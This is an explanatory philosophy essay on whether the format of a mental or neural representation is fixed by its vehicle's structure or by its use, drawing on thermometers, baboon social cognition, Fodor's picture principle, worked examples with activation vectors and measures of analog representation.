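# What fixes the format of a mental or neural representation: the structure of its vehicle or the way it is used

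## What is the format of a representation, and what could fix it?

A representation is a state that is about something beyond itself. A map is about a region, a sentence may be about today's weather, and many psychologists and neuroscientists hold that brain states are about faces, places and other animals in much the same sense. Engineers and philosophers now also talk this way about the internal states of artificial neural networks. Two representations of the same thing can still differ. A street plan and a written list of directions may carry much the same information about a town, but the plan is far more helpful to someone who has missed a turning. Philosophers and cognitive scientists attribute this difference to format, which is roughly whether a representation is picture-like, map-like, sentence-like or something with no everyday name.

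People can usually tell the format of a map or a sentence by looking at it, but they can't look at a memory, so researchers need an account of what makes an internal state picture-like or sentence-like. Some hold that format depends on how the state is organised, or on how that organisation corresponds to what the state represents. Others hold that it depends on what the rest of the system does, or could do, with the state.

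### Content, vehicle, medium, format

Two thermometers hang on a kitchen wall. One is a column of coloured alcohol in a glass tube, and the other is a digital display that shows the numeral 21. Both represent the temperature of the kitchen as 21 degrees. The content of a representation is what it is about, or what it presents as being the case, so the two thermometers have the same content, or very nearly.

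The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content. In the thermometer it is the height of the column, and in the display it is the pattern of lit segments. The medium is the stuff vehicles are made of, with all the ways it can vary. Alcohol in a tube can vary in colour and purity as well as height, but someone reading the thermometer uses only the height. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023) state the general rule in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* that only the physical properties to which an interpreter or a system is sensitive belong to the vehicle. The vehicle of a paper map therefore includes the printed shapes and colours but not the type of paper. The vehicles in a brain are most likely some aspect of neural activity, such as the rate at which neurons fire, and do not include the neurons' colour or smell.

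Format is how a vehicle encodes its content, as distinct from which content it encodes. A liquid thermometer encodes temperature by the height of its column, and each extra degree adds about the same length. A digital thermometer encodes temperature in numerals, using a rule about tens and units, and the physical state of its display follows the temperature in no simple way. For example, on an ordinary seven-segment panel the numeral 20 lights eleven segments and the numeral 21 lights seven. The column is a standard example of an analog representation, which represents one quantity by another, so that order or distance among the vehicles mirrors order or distance among the contents. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, treats the liquid thermometer as the one-dimensional case of what photographs, maps and three-dimensional models do in several dimensions.

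A downstream process is whatever part of a system takes a vehicle as input and acts on it. For the kitchen devices, this may be a person who reads them or a thermostat that switches the heating. Inside a brain, it is another group of neurons. The kitchen devices are a poor guide here, because public representations get their meaning partly from conventions and from the intentions of the people who use them. As Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani point out in *Frames of Discovery and the Formats of Cognitive Representation*, internal representations cannot get their meaning this way, because theorists use them to explain how a creature comes to have intentions and conventions in the first place. An account of internal format therefore cannot rely on a reader who understands.

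### Why content and vehicle are not enough

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani use format to explain two things. One is a system's behaviour, which they explain by the transformations the system can perform on its representations. The other is why, given those transformations, some tasks take more time, energy or steps than others.

The kitchen thermometer and the display illustrate both jobs. To find the temperature halfway between this morning's and tonight's, someone with the thermometer can mark the two heights and measure to the middle, while someone with the display has to add and divide. To round down to the nearest ten degrees, someone with the display can cover the last digit and read a zero in its place. This is harder with the thermometer unless there is a scale beside the tube. Explaining these differences requires facts about how each set of vehicles varies and how its members relate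 to one another. The contents can't explain them, because the two devices represent the same temperatures, and neither can a description of one vehicle at one moment.

Camp, a philosopher, applied this kind of reasoning to baboons, where nobody can inspect the device. The observations come from the primatologists Seyfarth and Cheney, whose *Primate social knowledge and the origins of language* (2007) describes a group of about 80 baboons in the Okavango Delta of Botswana, including 20 to 25 adult females. Females stay in the group for life and form a hierarchy with two levels. Families are ranked, and females are ranked within each family, so an order might run A1, A2, B1, B2, B3, with every member of family A above every member of family B. A female gives a threat-grunt only to a female below her, and a scream only to a female above her.

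This regularity allowed the researchers to simulate quarrels that violated the hierarchy. They recorded known individuals and played sequences of their calls from a hidden loudspeaker. In one sequence, B3 threat-grunted and B1 screamed, as if rank had reversed within a family. In another, C3 threat-grunted and B1 screamed, as if rank had reversed between families. A control sequence respected the hierarchy. Listeners reacted only weakly to the control and the reversal within a family, but more strongly to the reversal between families. The number of ranks separating the callers does not explain the effect, because the researchers controlled for it by drawing callers from large and small families. Baboons apparently classify one another by rank and family at the same time, and a reversal between families threatens the standing of both families, while a reversal within a family concerns two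 sisters or a mother and daughter.

These results bear on the content of baboons' representations, which are of individuals, ranks and families. We can safely assume that the vehicles are patterns of neural activity, but how these patterns encode the hierarchy is still open. Seyfarth and Cheney concluded that baboons have a language of thought, an inner medium that shares important properties with sentences, because baboons' social knowledge is discrete, hierarchical, rule-governed, open-ended and propositional. Camp discussed this claim in *A language of baboon thought?* (2009). In the abstract of a talk listed by Rutgers (2009), she argued that a medium could have all five properties and still express far less than a language can.

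Her alternative, as Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani report it, is a format akin to a tree diagram, such as a family tree. Part of its appeal is that it is easy to update. For twenty females, a store with one sentence for each pair would hold 190 sentences. If a family of four overtook the family of five just above it, twenty sentences would need correcting, whereas moving one branch of a tree would change all twenty relations at once. A tree would also help to explain what baboons cannot do. A sentence-like medium can express nearly anything, so if baboons had one, it would be puzzling that they used it so well for social rank but showed so little of that power in other tasks.

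The argument from updating is weaker than it looks. A sentence-like store could hold the sentence that family B outranks family C, together with a rule for working out the pairs, and the whole upheaval would require only one correction. The number of corrections depends on both the store and the process that uses it. The argument from limits is stronger, although a limit on behaviour can have causes other than format. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani themselves treat the tree as a heuristic, a first sketch of the properties that the baboon's representations should have, which researchers can correct against evidence from psychology and neuroscience.

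The example does at least show that a theory of format has to justify using the notion. If contents and vehicles could explain everything that baboons, brains and networks do, we would have no reason to talk about formats as well. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani accept this, and add that science might also have to give up formats if the relevant properties of vehicles varied so unsystematically from one context to the next that any grouping of them would be arbitrary.

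### Four answers to the question of what fixes format

Format could depend on the structure of the vehicle. A thermometer's column varies smoothly in height, whereas a digital thermometer's display jumps between separate patterns. Format could also depend on the mapping from vehicles to contents. A taller column represents a higher temperature, while a place-value rule connects each numeral with its temperature. It could depend on the kind of content, so that a representation is analog because it represents a magnitude, for example. Or it could depend on use, meaning the operations that later processing performs, or can perform, on the vehicle.

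Each answer has defenders, though they do not always agree about who holds which view. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani sort the literature by the first three answers and call vehicle-based accounts the more common family. They count their own account among these, even though they define a format by its "computational profile", the limits on the values that vehicles can take and on how vehicles constrain one another, which determine what transformations the vehicles can undergo. Lee, Myers and Rabin, in *The Structure of Analog Representation*, argue for the mapping. They hold that the rules for interpreting vehicles make a representation analog, and that neither vehicles nor contents alone are enough to identify it as such. Those who look to content include the philosophers John Haugeland, who tied formats to different kinds of represented element, and Christopher Peacocke, for whom analog representations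 are those that represent magnitudes. Beck (2023), in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, divides the views differently. He separates a "mirroring" conception, on which analog representations preserve the structure of what they represent, from a "practical" one, which concerns what can be done with them, and he places Peacocke under the practical conception.

Accounts that appeal to the vehicle or to the mapping both count here as structure-based, because both start from how the vehicle is organised. Accounts that appeal to later operations are use-based. Content-based accounts are a third kind, and the two devices on the kitchen wall are a problem for them, because the devices differ in format but represent the same magnitude. A defender of a content-based account has to find some difference in what the devices represent, perhaps that the column gives the temperature to any fraction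 of a degree while the display gives only whole degrees.

### What counts as the structure of a vehicle

A vehicle has many structures, so we can't determine its format just by examining it. A structure-based account must also specify which structure matters, which makes it less simple than it sounds.

Digital computers are the clearest example. The voltage at a point in a circuit varies continuously within its limits, like the column of alcohol, but the circuits that receive it respond only to whether it falls in the range that counts as 0 or the range that counts as 1. Whether we find continuous variation or two values therefore depends on whether we study the medium or the voltage's effects downstream. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani classify the voltage by its effects, so they hold that it has one computationally relevant degree of freedom, with two settings, and that its finer variation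 is not part of the vehicle.

Laboratories have long used mercury thermometers with a wire fixed inside the tube at a chosen height. When the mercury reaches the wire, it closes an electrical circuit that turns off a heater. The column rises smoothly, and a person can read dozens of temperatures from it, but the heater responds only to whether the mercury touches the wire. If the column's smooth variation fixes the format, the thermometer has a single, analog format. If the format depends on the variation to which a downstream process is sensitive, the same column at the same moment has an analog format for the person and a two-valued format for the heater.

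On the second reading, the structure-based account depends partly on the system that uses the representation, because it counts only the properties to which that system is sensitive. This need not make the account use-based, because a system can be sensitive to a property without performing any particular operation on it. The heater's circuit, for example, is sensitive to contact whatever an engineer connects it to. Still, the two camps are closer than their slogans suggest, and a defender of structure should say whether the relevant structure belongs to the whole medium or only to the part of it that makes a difference to the system.

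Defenders of use face a similar problem, because the medium limits what a process can do with a vehicle. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani note that ink on paper usually can't be overwritten cleanly, whereas text in computer memory can. So a sentence on paper and a sentence in memory permit different transformations, yet few people would want to say that they differ in format. Defenders of use therefore have to specify which operations matter to format.

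### Why neural networks sharpen the question

Public representations that differ in format usually have visibly different vehicles. Artificial neural networks don't offer this clue, because they represent everything, whether an image, a position on a map or the grammar of a sentence, with activation vectors. A network consists of layers of simple units. At each step, every unit has an activity, which is a number, and the units of one layer influence those of the next through connections whose strengths are set in training. An activation vector is the list of activities of a group of units at one step.

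Suppose a layer of twenty units has to encode a temperature between 0 and 99 degrees. Training might produce a code in which one unit's activity rises with the temperature, 0.20 at 20 degrees and 0.21 at 21, while the other nineteen units stay at zero. It might instead produce a code in which ten units stand for the tens digit and ten for the ones digit, with one unit in each group set to 1 and the rest to 0. The first code resembles the column and the second resembles the display. In both cases, printing the layer's state gives a list of twenty numbers.

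Saying that vectors have a geometry doesn't help either, because there is a distance between any two lists of the same length. In the digit code, the vector for 20 is as far from the vector for 21 as from the vector for 80. Two entries differ by 1 in each comparison, so the distance is √2. The vector for 19 is farther from the vector for 20, at a distance of 2, because both digits change and four entries differ. In the single-unit code, distances are proportional to differences in temperature, but a later layer may not use this. If the only unit that receives the signal stays at zero until its input passes 0.20 and then switches fully on, it responds to the rising activity as the heater's circuit responds to the mercury.

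Philosophers who work on large language models disagree about how many formats of representation these models can have. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues against looking for a single vehicle or format in a network and allows that one network may contain several of each. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, the introduction to a special issue on representation in neuroscience and AI, explain that on this pluralist view the vehicles might be single units, patterns of activation or regions of activation space, and the formats might be analog, structural or symbolic. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, thinks the options are far fewer. He argues that human language relies on formats richer than linear ones, and that the transformer, the network design behind these models, supports at best linear formats for processing. His argument relies mainly on features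 of the architecture that don't depend on what a model has learned. Klein and Mallory could disagree about format even if they agreed on every number in every vector.

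## Does cutting a representation into parts show whether it is a picture?

A structure-based account has to say which structure fixes format, and the best-known proposal is to cut a representation into parts and check whether each part represents some of what the whole represents. Any piece of a photograph of a giraffe shows some of the giraffe or its surroundings, whereas a piece of the sentence "the giraffe is eating leaves" may be a string like "affe is ea", which describes nothing. If mental representations differ in the same way, a theorist could tell a picture-like state from a sentence-like one by how its parts relate to its content, without asking what the rest of the mind does with it.

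### The picture principle and its versions

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that if P is a picture of X, then "parts of P are pictures of ...". He called this the picture principle, in "The Revenge of the Given" (2007) and again in his book *LOT 2* (2008). Others call it the parts principle. Kulvicki (2014), in *Analog Representation and the Parts Principle*, finds the idea implicit in writing on pictures as far back as Alberti in the fifteenth century. In 1976 the philosopher Elliott Sober used it to separate pictures from language, claiming that "successive snippings never destroy representationality". The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn made a similar claim about mental images in 1980.

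Fodor contrasted pictures with sentences, which have privileged parts. "John loves Mary" divides into "John" and "loves Mary", and "loves Mary" divides into "loves" and "Mary". These are its constituents, and the meaning of the sentence depends on what they mean and how they combine. "John loves" and "John … Mary" are also parts of the sentence, but they are not constituents. Fodor thought that pictures have no constituents in this sense or, put another way, that every part of a picture is one. He allowed that some representations might be neither picture-like nor sentence-like, but said he could not think of a good candidate.

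The principle has different versions, depending on which parts it covers. On the any-cut version, every part of the vehicle, however it is cut, represents a part of what the whole represents. A version about only some parts would be useless as a test. "John loves Mary" would pass it, because "Mary" represents one of the people the sentence is about. Fodor's considered view is a little weaker than the any-cut version. Clarke (2023), in *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind*, reports that Fodor allows the cutting to stop at the smallest representational elements, such as pixels. On this grain version, each element, and any collection of elements, represents a part of the scene.

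We can also divide the content in different ways. Its parts may be regions of the scene, such as the top left corner, or they may include properties, such as a colour. The philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn holds that picture-like perceptual states represent properties holistically. On his view, early vision represents a brown triangle without separate vehicles for its colour and shape, just as no piece of a colour photograph shows the triangle's shape without its colour.

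### Cuts that leave nothing

Some counterexamples are easy to dismiss. For example, a layer shaved off the back of a photograph shows nothing. Kulvicki replies that the principle covers only cuts through the properties that do the representing, and the back of the paper isn't part of the vehicle.

Small pieces are harder to deal with. The grain version handles half a pixel by stopping at the pixel, and Kulvicki accepts that a fragment of four pixels may not be a picture, though he thinks it still represents something. But the grain version needs a way to identify the elements. A printer that has only black ink can produce grey by scattering black dots, and no single dot represents a shade of grey, because the shade depends on how many dots fall in an area. The smallest element that represents a grey is then the smallest area over which a viewer's eye averages. Its size varies with the eye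 and the viewing distance, so the ink alone doesn't determine it.

The philosopher Piotr Kozak denies that every part of an image represents something. The commentary on his work in The Brains Blog's *Images, Canonical Decomposition, and Perceptual Recognition* (2023) supports this with the example of an arbitrary slice of Philippe de Champaigne's portrait of Saint Augustine. Kozak concludes that images, like sentences, have a canonical decomposition. Balog (2009) argues in *Jerry Fodor on non-conceptual content* that the patch of Leonardo's *Last Supper* that represents Judas's eyes does so only in the context of the whole painting. A matching patch of canvas elsewhere might represent the marking on a snake.

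Defenders can answer that the principle concerns a part while it is still in the picture, where the patch does represent Judas's eyes. This saves the principle but undermines Fodor's claim that pictures, like sentences, are compositional, so that the content of the whole depends on the contents of the parts. If each part has its content only because of where it sits in the whole, Balog sees no way to compute the content of the whole from the parts, except in a "quixotic sense".

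Maps with symbols fail the any-cut version of the parts test. Half of the cross that marks a church does not represent half of the church, and the "w" in the label "Antwerp" does not represent a part of the city. A defender of the test can reply by separating the map's layers. Every region of the sheet represents a region of the land, while the crosses and labels work by other rules. Maley's *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts* similarly treats the arbitrary colours that distinguish types of road as non-analog information on a fundamentally analog representation. Greenberg's *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum* (2022) also classes maps as iconic, but it uses whether the relation between sign and content is natural or arbitrary as the criterion, rather than the parts. If the layers are separated, the parts test classifies the ways in which a vehicle represents, and one vehicle may represent in several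 ways.

With mental representations, it is hard even to find the parts. Balog points out that mental representations are aspects of brain events, and that arbitrary chunks of a brain event are too small or too scattered to represent parts of anything. A defender needs to say which neural events carry the representation and what counts as a part of them. Balog says she doesn't know how to solve this problem.

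She also doubts that Fodor's evidence bears on the principle. Checking a list of people's hair colours for red takes longer the more people it covers, which psychologists call an item effect. With a group photograph, a coloured filter shows any reddish hair at once, whether the picture has 5 people or 25. Fodor saw the same independence from number in Bela Julesz's experiments on depth. Julesz showed each eye an array of random dots, with some of the dots slightly displaced in one array, and viewers saw the displaced area stand out. Adding dots did not make the illusion harder to see. Fodor concluded that the visual system superimposes two unsegmented, picture-like impressions. Balog accepts that early vision carries information in a form that is not sentence-like, but the experiments do not show that every part of that form represents a part of the scene. The lack of an item effect counts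 in favour of pictures only if pictures and sentences are the only options.

### Magnitudes that have no parts

The liquid thermometer is a third case. Suppose a column 70 millimetres high represents 70 degrees. The column contains a stretch of 10 millimetres, but 70 degrees does not contain 10 degrees as a part, so Maley holds that the stretch represents nothing. Its length is only the height the column would have at 10 degrees, or would gain if the room warmed by 10 degrees. Extensive magnitudes, such as length and mass, have parts that add up to the whole, while intensive magnitudes, such as temperature, density and speed, do not.

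The reverse case is common in the brain. A neuron's firing rate may represent the weight on a muscle. The weight has parts, but, as the philosopher Christopher Peacocke noted, a rate of fifty spikes a second does not have a rate of seventeen a second as a part. Maley's general rule is that the parts principle holds only where one extensive magnitude represents another, as when distances on a photograph represent distances in a scene. The rule explains why the thermometer fails the test, but it also means that the test can't identify analog representation in general, since the thermometer fails it along with the sentence. A defender of picture-like states in the brain has to look for parts across many neurons, not within one neuron's firing rate. This is partly why the debate has concentrated on spatial parts. As Kulvicki notes, some areas of the brain have a spatial layout that mirrors the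 retina, whereas nothing about the brain's own colours suggests that it pictures colour.

Maley points out that whether voltages add as lengths do depends on the circuit. Two 1.5-volt batteries give 3 volts when connected in series but only 1.5 volts when connected in parallel. So whether a magnitude behaves as if it had parts doesn't always depend on the magnitude alone, which complicates the choice between structure and use.

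### Privileged parts in number and vision

Clarke objects to Fodor on different grounds, arguing that many picture-like or analog states do have constituents. His main case is the approximate number system, which people and many animals use to estimate how many things they see without counting. The psychologist Susan Carey had argued that its representations satisfy the parts principle, because a larger internal magnitude contains smaller ones. On her view, the symbol for 3 contains the symbol for 2, as a picture of a dog contains a picture of its tail.

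Clarke's model is a pair of buckets at a football match. Each time a team scores, someone pours a glass of water into that team's bucket. In this scheme, the water for three goals does contain the water for two. But the scorer could equally start with full buckets and remove a glass for each goal. If a full bucket holds twelve glasses, three goals leaves nine, and eight of those nine would represent four goals, which is not a part of three. Both schemes track the score, so Carey's conclusion depends on the assumption, which nobody has established, that the amount in the code increases with the number it represents.

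Clarke thinks even the ordinary bucket has privileged parts. Seven glassfuls of water represent seven goals, but half a glassful does not represent half a goal, because the system is not meant to represent half goals. Which amounts of water have meaning depends on how the scorer interprets them. If someone used the same bucket to measure rainfall, every amount, however small, would have meaning. This is a strong argument that parts can be privileged, but it relies on the user of the representation to privilege them, and a purely structural reading of the test was supposed to work without a user.

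For vision, Clarke begins with search experiments. People find a red circle among green circles about as quickly with 30 distractors as with 3. When the target is the only red square among red circles and green squares, search time rises steadily with each added distractor. The traditional explanation, from the psychologist Anne Treisman, is that early vision keeps colour and shape in separate feature maps, so finding a combination of the two requires checking locations across the maps one at a time. If so, the holistic version is false of early vision, because one vehicle represents the red and another the square.

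Fodor's defenders can fall back on the grain version, on which each element of each map represents something about some place. Clarke replies by citing an illusion in which people see fewer things when thin lines join pairs of dots, even if they try to ignore the lines. The visual system therefore seems to bind features into whole objects before it estimates their number. In a state that represents a brown triangle at the bottom left and a grey splodge at the top right, "brown triangle" is a constituent but "brown … splodge" is not, just as "John … Mary" is not a constituent of "John loves Mary".

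The reply that the mixed fragment still represents some of what the person sees, namely brown here and a splodge there, would let sentences pass the test too, since "John … Mary" represents two people the sentence is about. A better reply is that the features are bound in a different vehicle. Each feature map may satisfy the principle, while a later state, which represents whole objects, has constituents. The illusion shows that the number system works on bound objects, but it doesn't show that the state representing those objects is the one that first registered colour and shape.

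In *Mental structures*, Lande (2020) offers a way to find parts without making arbitrary cuts. If one kind of state can't occur without another, the second may be a constituent of the first. He discusses an experiment by Habak and colleagues (2004), who showed people an outline between a smaller and a larger one and asked whether the middle outline differed from a perfect circle. The task became much harder when the bumps and dents of the surrounding outlines lined up with those of the middle one. Changing the brightness of the surrounding outlines, or the orientation of their tiny fragments, made little difference, but moving their curves out of line removed the effect. Habak and colleagues concluded that people can't represent the outline's shape without representing the curvature of its segments.

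Lande takes such results as evidence that representations of curved segments are parts of the representation of the shape. He also argues that researchers can often decide between such claims without a detailed model of the processing, which favors the structural view. But even if the representation of the shape cannot occur without representations of curvature, it may not contain them. They might belong to an earlier stage that causes the representation of the shape and then ends. Lande makes the inference only with other things being equal, and evidence that both states are present at the same time would strengthen it. Either way, the outline divides at its bumps and dents, and an arbitrary arc of it does not count as a part.

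### Widening the notion of a part

Kulvicki thinks the principle is nearly right, but that spatial cutting is only one way to ignore some of a picture's details. Someone looking at a colour photograph can also disregard hue and attend to the pattern of light and dark, or disregard fine texture and attend to broad shapes. Under his revised principle, whenever one abstracts over the features that do the representing, the result represents an abstraction over the content. The thermometer now satisfies the principle, because "somewhere between the marks for 73 and 74" is an abstraction over the column's height, and it represents a temperature between 73 and 74 degrees. The phrase "the freezing point of water" does not satisfy it. That temperature lies between −40 and 40 degrees, but no coarser way of looking at the phrase represents this range.

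One objection is that too many things count as abstractions. "Being either 1, 5, 0.2 or 56 inches high" is also an abstraction over a height of one inch, and it corresponds to a useless jumble of temperatures. Kulvicki answers that the relevant abstractions are the ones people make in ordinary use. A reader at a distance may be unsure whether a column is slightly more or less than an inch high, but nobody confuses one inch with 56. This answer is reasonable for wall thermometers, but in a brain or a network a downstream process takes the reader's place, so applying the revised principle requires knowing what that process can distinguish.

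Maley accepts most of the examples but objects to describing them in terms of parts. Superimposing the red, green and blue layers of a colour photograph recovers the original, but he denies that the layers are parts in the strict sense, because colour is not an extensive magnitude. He thinks theorists should focus less on parts and more on the dimensions along which a vehicle varies and how one can restrict them. According to both Maley and Clarke, the philosopher Tyler Burge appeals to a natural isomorphism, a one-to-one mapping that preserves relations. This account fits the thermometer without cutting it into parts. Maley objects that a ticking second hand on a watch has only sixty positions for far more than sixty instants, though a defender of the account could accept a many-to-one mapping.

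### A picture in nine numbers

To apply the principle to an activation vector, we have to choose what counts as a part. Suppose an image has nine patches in three rows of three, each with a brightness from 0 to 9, and nine units of a network hold these values row by row. If only the centre patch is bright, the fifth unit holds 9 and the others hold 0. Each unit depicts one patch, and any collection of units depicts a region, perhaps a scattered one, so the vector satisfies the grain version of the principle.

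A suitable rotation of the nine axes can be built from three rows of numbers, a = (2, −1, 2)/3, b = (2, 2, −1)/3 and c = (−1, 2, 2)/3. Each row has length 1 and is at right angles to the other two. Each of the nine ordered pairs, from (a, a) to (c, c), gives one new axis. For the pair (a, b), the weight on the patch in row i and column j of the image is the i-th number of a times the j-th number of b. Each new entry of the vector is the sum of the nine brightnesses, each multiplied by its weight.

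| Image | Original nine entries | Rotated nine entries |
|---|---|---|
| Only the centre patch bright | 0, 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −2, −2, −2, 4, 4, −2, 4, 4 |
| Centre and top left patches bright | 9, 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 2, −4, 2, 8, 2, −4, 2, 5 |

The rotation loses no information. It preserves the distance between every pair of images, including the distance of 9 between these two. We can recover the brightness of the centre patch by multiplying the rotated entries by 1, −2, −2, −2, 4, 4, −2, 4 and 4, adding the results and dividing by 9. This gives the correct value, 9, for both images in the table. If a downstream unit used to switch on when the fifth entry exceeded 5, giving it these nine weights, each divided by 9, will make it respond to every image exactly as before.

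After the rotation, however, no single entry depicts a patch. The first rotated entry rises when any corner or the centre gets brighter and falls when the middle patch of any side gets brighter. The first three entries used to be the top row of the image, and now each depends on all nine patches. If the parts of the vector are its entries, the original passes the test and the rotated vector fails it, although the information, the distances and the behaviour are the same.

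A defender of structure might accept this result and say, with some justification, that the format has changed. If the fifth unit fails and stays at zero, the original code loses the centre patch and keeps the other eight intact. With the rotated code, and only the centre patch bright, the decoded image is wrong in all nine patches, though never by more than 1.8. Many networks also set negative activities to zero, unit by unit, which would leave the original vector unchanged but erase four entries of the first rotated one. So the division into units can matter a great deal, but in these cases it matters because something damages or transforms the units one at a time. If later layers receive only weighted sums of all the units, the difference between the two codes does not affect what the network does.

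### Choosing other parts

The defender can also say that the right parts are the vector's components along certain directions in activation space, not its individual entries. A direction is a fixed pattern of weights, and a subspace contains every vector that can be made by scaling and adding a given set of directions. The weights that recover the centre patch define one direction, and eight similar patterns define directions for the other patches. Splitting the rotated vector along these nine directions gives components that each represent a patch again. The top row of the image corresponds to a three-dimensional subspace. Kulvicki's revised principle allows such parts, since it already counts the coarse pattern in a photograph as a part, although that pattern cannot be physically cut out.

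If subspaces count as parts, the any-cut version fails even for the original vector. One subspace is the direction that weights the top left and bottom right patches equally. The component along it is the same whether the top left patch is bright and the bottom right dark or the other way round, so it depicts neither patch. Only some subspaces can matter, then, but having privileged parts was supposed to be the mark of sentences. The grain version can accommodate privileged parts. It needs nine privileged elements, but it treats all 511 possible collections of them equally, and each collection depicts a region. In a sentence, by contrast, most collections of words are not constituents.

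If these nine directions are chosen because they depict patches, then all of the infinitely many rotated versions of the image pass the test. So does any code from which weighted sums can recover the brightnesses. The test would then show that the information is present in a convenient form, but not whether that form is a picture. The defender needs a reason for choosing these directions besides the fact that they give the desired result.

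One way to justify a choice of parts is by how later units read the layer. If they read it through exactly those nine patterns of weights, the patches are parts for that network. This is a good reason, but it brings use into a structural test. The other way, closer in spirit to Lande's method, is by the set of vectors that the layer actually takes. Suppose the network only ever sees images with one bright patch, of varying brightness. All its vectors then lie on nine lines through zero, in the rotated code as in the original, and the lines mark out the patches whether or not anything reads them. If brightness instead varies equally in every direction, the vectors form a round cloud, and its shape doesn't favour the patches over any other nine directions at right angles. Structure alone can therefore identify the parts of some layers but not others.

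## What structure makes a representation analog or map-like?

A vehicle can have other kinds of structure besides parts. The possible heights of a thermometer's column are ordered in the same way as the temperatures they represent, even though no stretch of the column represents part of a temperature. Many philosophers hold that such a match makes the thermometer analog, and some think that a similar match in more dimensions makes something a map. They disagree about which kind of structure has to match, and about whether that structure is in the vehicles or in the rules that assign contents to them.

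### Density, and quantities that change in steps

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an influential answer in 1968. As Lee and colleagues summarise his view, a system is analog when its vehicles and contents are both dense, meaning that between any two vehicles there is always a third, and likewise for contents. An idealised column of alcohol in a thermometer meets this condition. A display that shows whole degrees does not, because it has no numeral between 20 and 21.

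Goodman's condition excludes a second hand that ticks, although a ticking hand seems to represent time in much the same way as one that sweeps. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1971 that a quantity that changes in steps can still be an analog representation. Maley agrees, and points to twentieth-century analog computers, which used discontinuous circuit elements to represent discontinuous functions.

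Density is also too broad a criterion for analog representation. Suppose a mapmaker has infinitely many shades of red and pairs each with a population density at random. The shades and the densities may both be dense, but a reader can't see from the colours which areas are more crowded. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody could safely read such a map, because someone who mistook shade 42 for 42.1 might read 670 people per square kilometre as 11. If darker shades represented denser populations, the same mistake would cause only a small error. So dense systems need to preserve order to be usable, which would explain why they are usually analog even though density isn't what makes them so.

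### Mirroring, one-to-one or not

Maley himself requires that some physical magnitude of the vehicle increase and decrease with the quantity it represents. That magnitude may stay the same when the quantity changes slightly, but it must not change unless the quantity does. A ticking second hand can stand still while half a second passes, but it never moves unless time has passed. The smallest difference that a device can represent is its resolution.

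Maley also applies the condition to neurons. The simple case is a cell that fires faster as a stimulus gets stronger. A visual cell tuned to one orientation is harder to classify. It fires fastest when a line is at its preferred angle and slows equally if the line turns ten degrees left or right, so strictly speaking its rate mirrors the distance from the preferred angle and not the angle itself.

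Two mathematical terms make mirroring exact. Suppose three instruments each represent the same four temperatures by the height of a column.

| Temperature | Fine column | Coarse column | Scrambled column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1 cm | 1 cm | 3 cm |
| 20° | 2 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 30° | 3 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm |
| 40° | 4 cm | 2 cm | 2 cm |

A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves a relation. Here "no warmer than" among temperatures corresponds to "no taller than" among heights. The fine and coarse columns are both homomorphisms, because whenever one temperature is no warmer than another, its height is no taller. The scrambled column is not, because it gives 10° a height of 3 cm and 20° a height of 1 cm. An isomorphism must also be one-to-one, and the relation must hold among the heights exactly when it holds among the temperatures. Only the fine column is an isomorphism, because the coarse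 one gives 10° and 20° the same height.

Maley writes his condition for the thermometer with "less than". Only the fine column meets this condition, because 10° and 20° have the same height in the coarse column. A condition that lets several temperatures share a height has to use "less than or equal to" instead.

Maley prefers homomorphism because most instruments are coarser than what they measure. A thermometer column that moves in whole centimetres from 0 to 100 has only 101 heights, far fewer than the number of temperatures, so the two can't be mapped one to one. He adds that two stopwatches of different precision measure the same thing, and it would be odd to say that they measure differently structured times. A defender of isomorphism can reply that each height represents a band of temperatures, say from 20 up to 21 degrees, so that heights and bands match one to one. This works, but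 it makes the contents vary with the instrument's precision. Homomorphism avoids this by treating coarseness as a feature of the mapping.

### Rules that map structure onto structure

Lee and colleagues object that a pairing of vehicles with contents, even an orderly one, does not by itself determine format. They compare a spy who taps out Morse code on a desk with a geologist who taps to describe a pattern of seismic waves. The two series of taps could be indistinguishable, but the geologist's are analog and the spy's are symbolic, their term for the kind of representation found in words, numerals and codes.

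Lee and colleagues distinguish analog from symbolic representations by the rules that a system uses to get from vehicles to contents. Two maps might each use 100 shades of red for 100 population densities. On one map, the only rule is that darker shades represent denser populations. The other uses a stipulated list that pairs shades with densities one by one. Lee and colleagues hold that the first map is analog and the second symbolic, even if every shade happens to represent the same density on both.

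Lee and colleagues call a relation rulebound if the system's rules involve it. For a thermometer, "taller than" is rulebound but "redder than" is not. A system is fully analog in one respect if its interpretation is an isomorphism with respect to the rulebound relations. But a map with only its two darkest shades swapped is surely more analog than a random one, so Lee and colleagues replace this all-or-nothing test with three measures of how analog a system is.

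A system's degree of analog mirroring is the size of its largest portion that passes the isomorphism test, divided by the size of the whole system. The map with two shades swapped scores 0.99, because removing one shade and one density leaves a perfect match. A system with no rule-bound relations scores 0.

Analog purity is the proportion of representational differences that structure accounts for. Suppose ten letters stand for ten cities, and each letter comes in three sizes, for large, medium and small populations. A sign's structural profile is the set of rulebound relations it bears to the other signs. A big A and a big B share a structural profile because they are larger than exactly the same signs, so the thirty signs have only three structural profiles. Signs of the same size differ only in their nominal profiles, and there are ten of these, one for each letter. Purity is the number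 of structural profiles divided by the total number of structural and nominal profiles, here 3/13. If every sign has its own structural profile, there are no nominal profiles and purity is 1.

Analog mass is the number of structural profiles. It distinguishes a heat map with 1,000 colours from one with 10, although both have the same mirroring and purity. The definitions give these scores for the devices discussed so far, with the second hand treated as representing the sixty seconds of a minute.

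| System | Mirroring | Purity | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer with 100 heights | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Ticking second hand with 60 positions | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Digital display with 100 numerals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten letters in three sizes | 1 | 3/13 | 3 |

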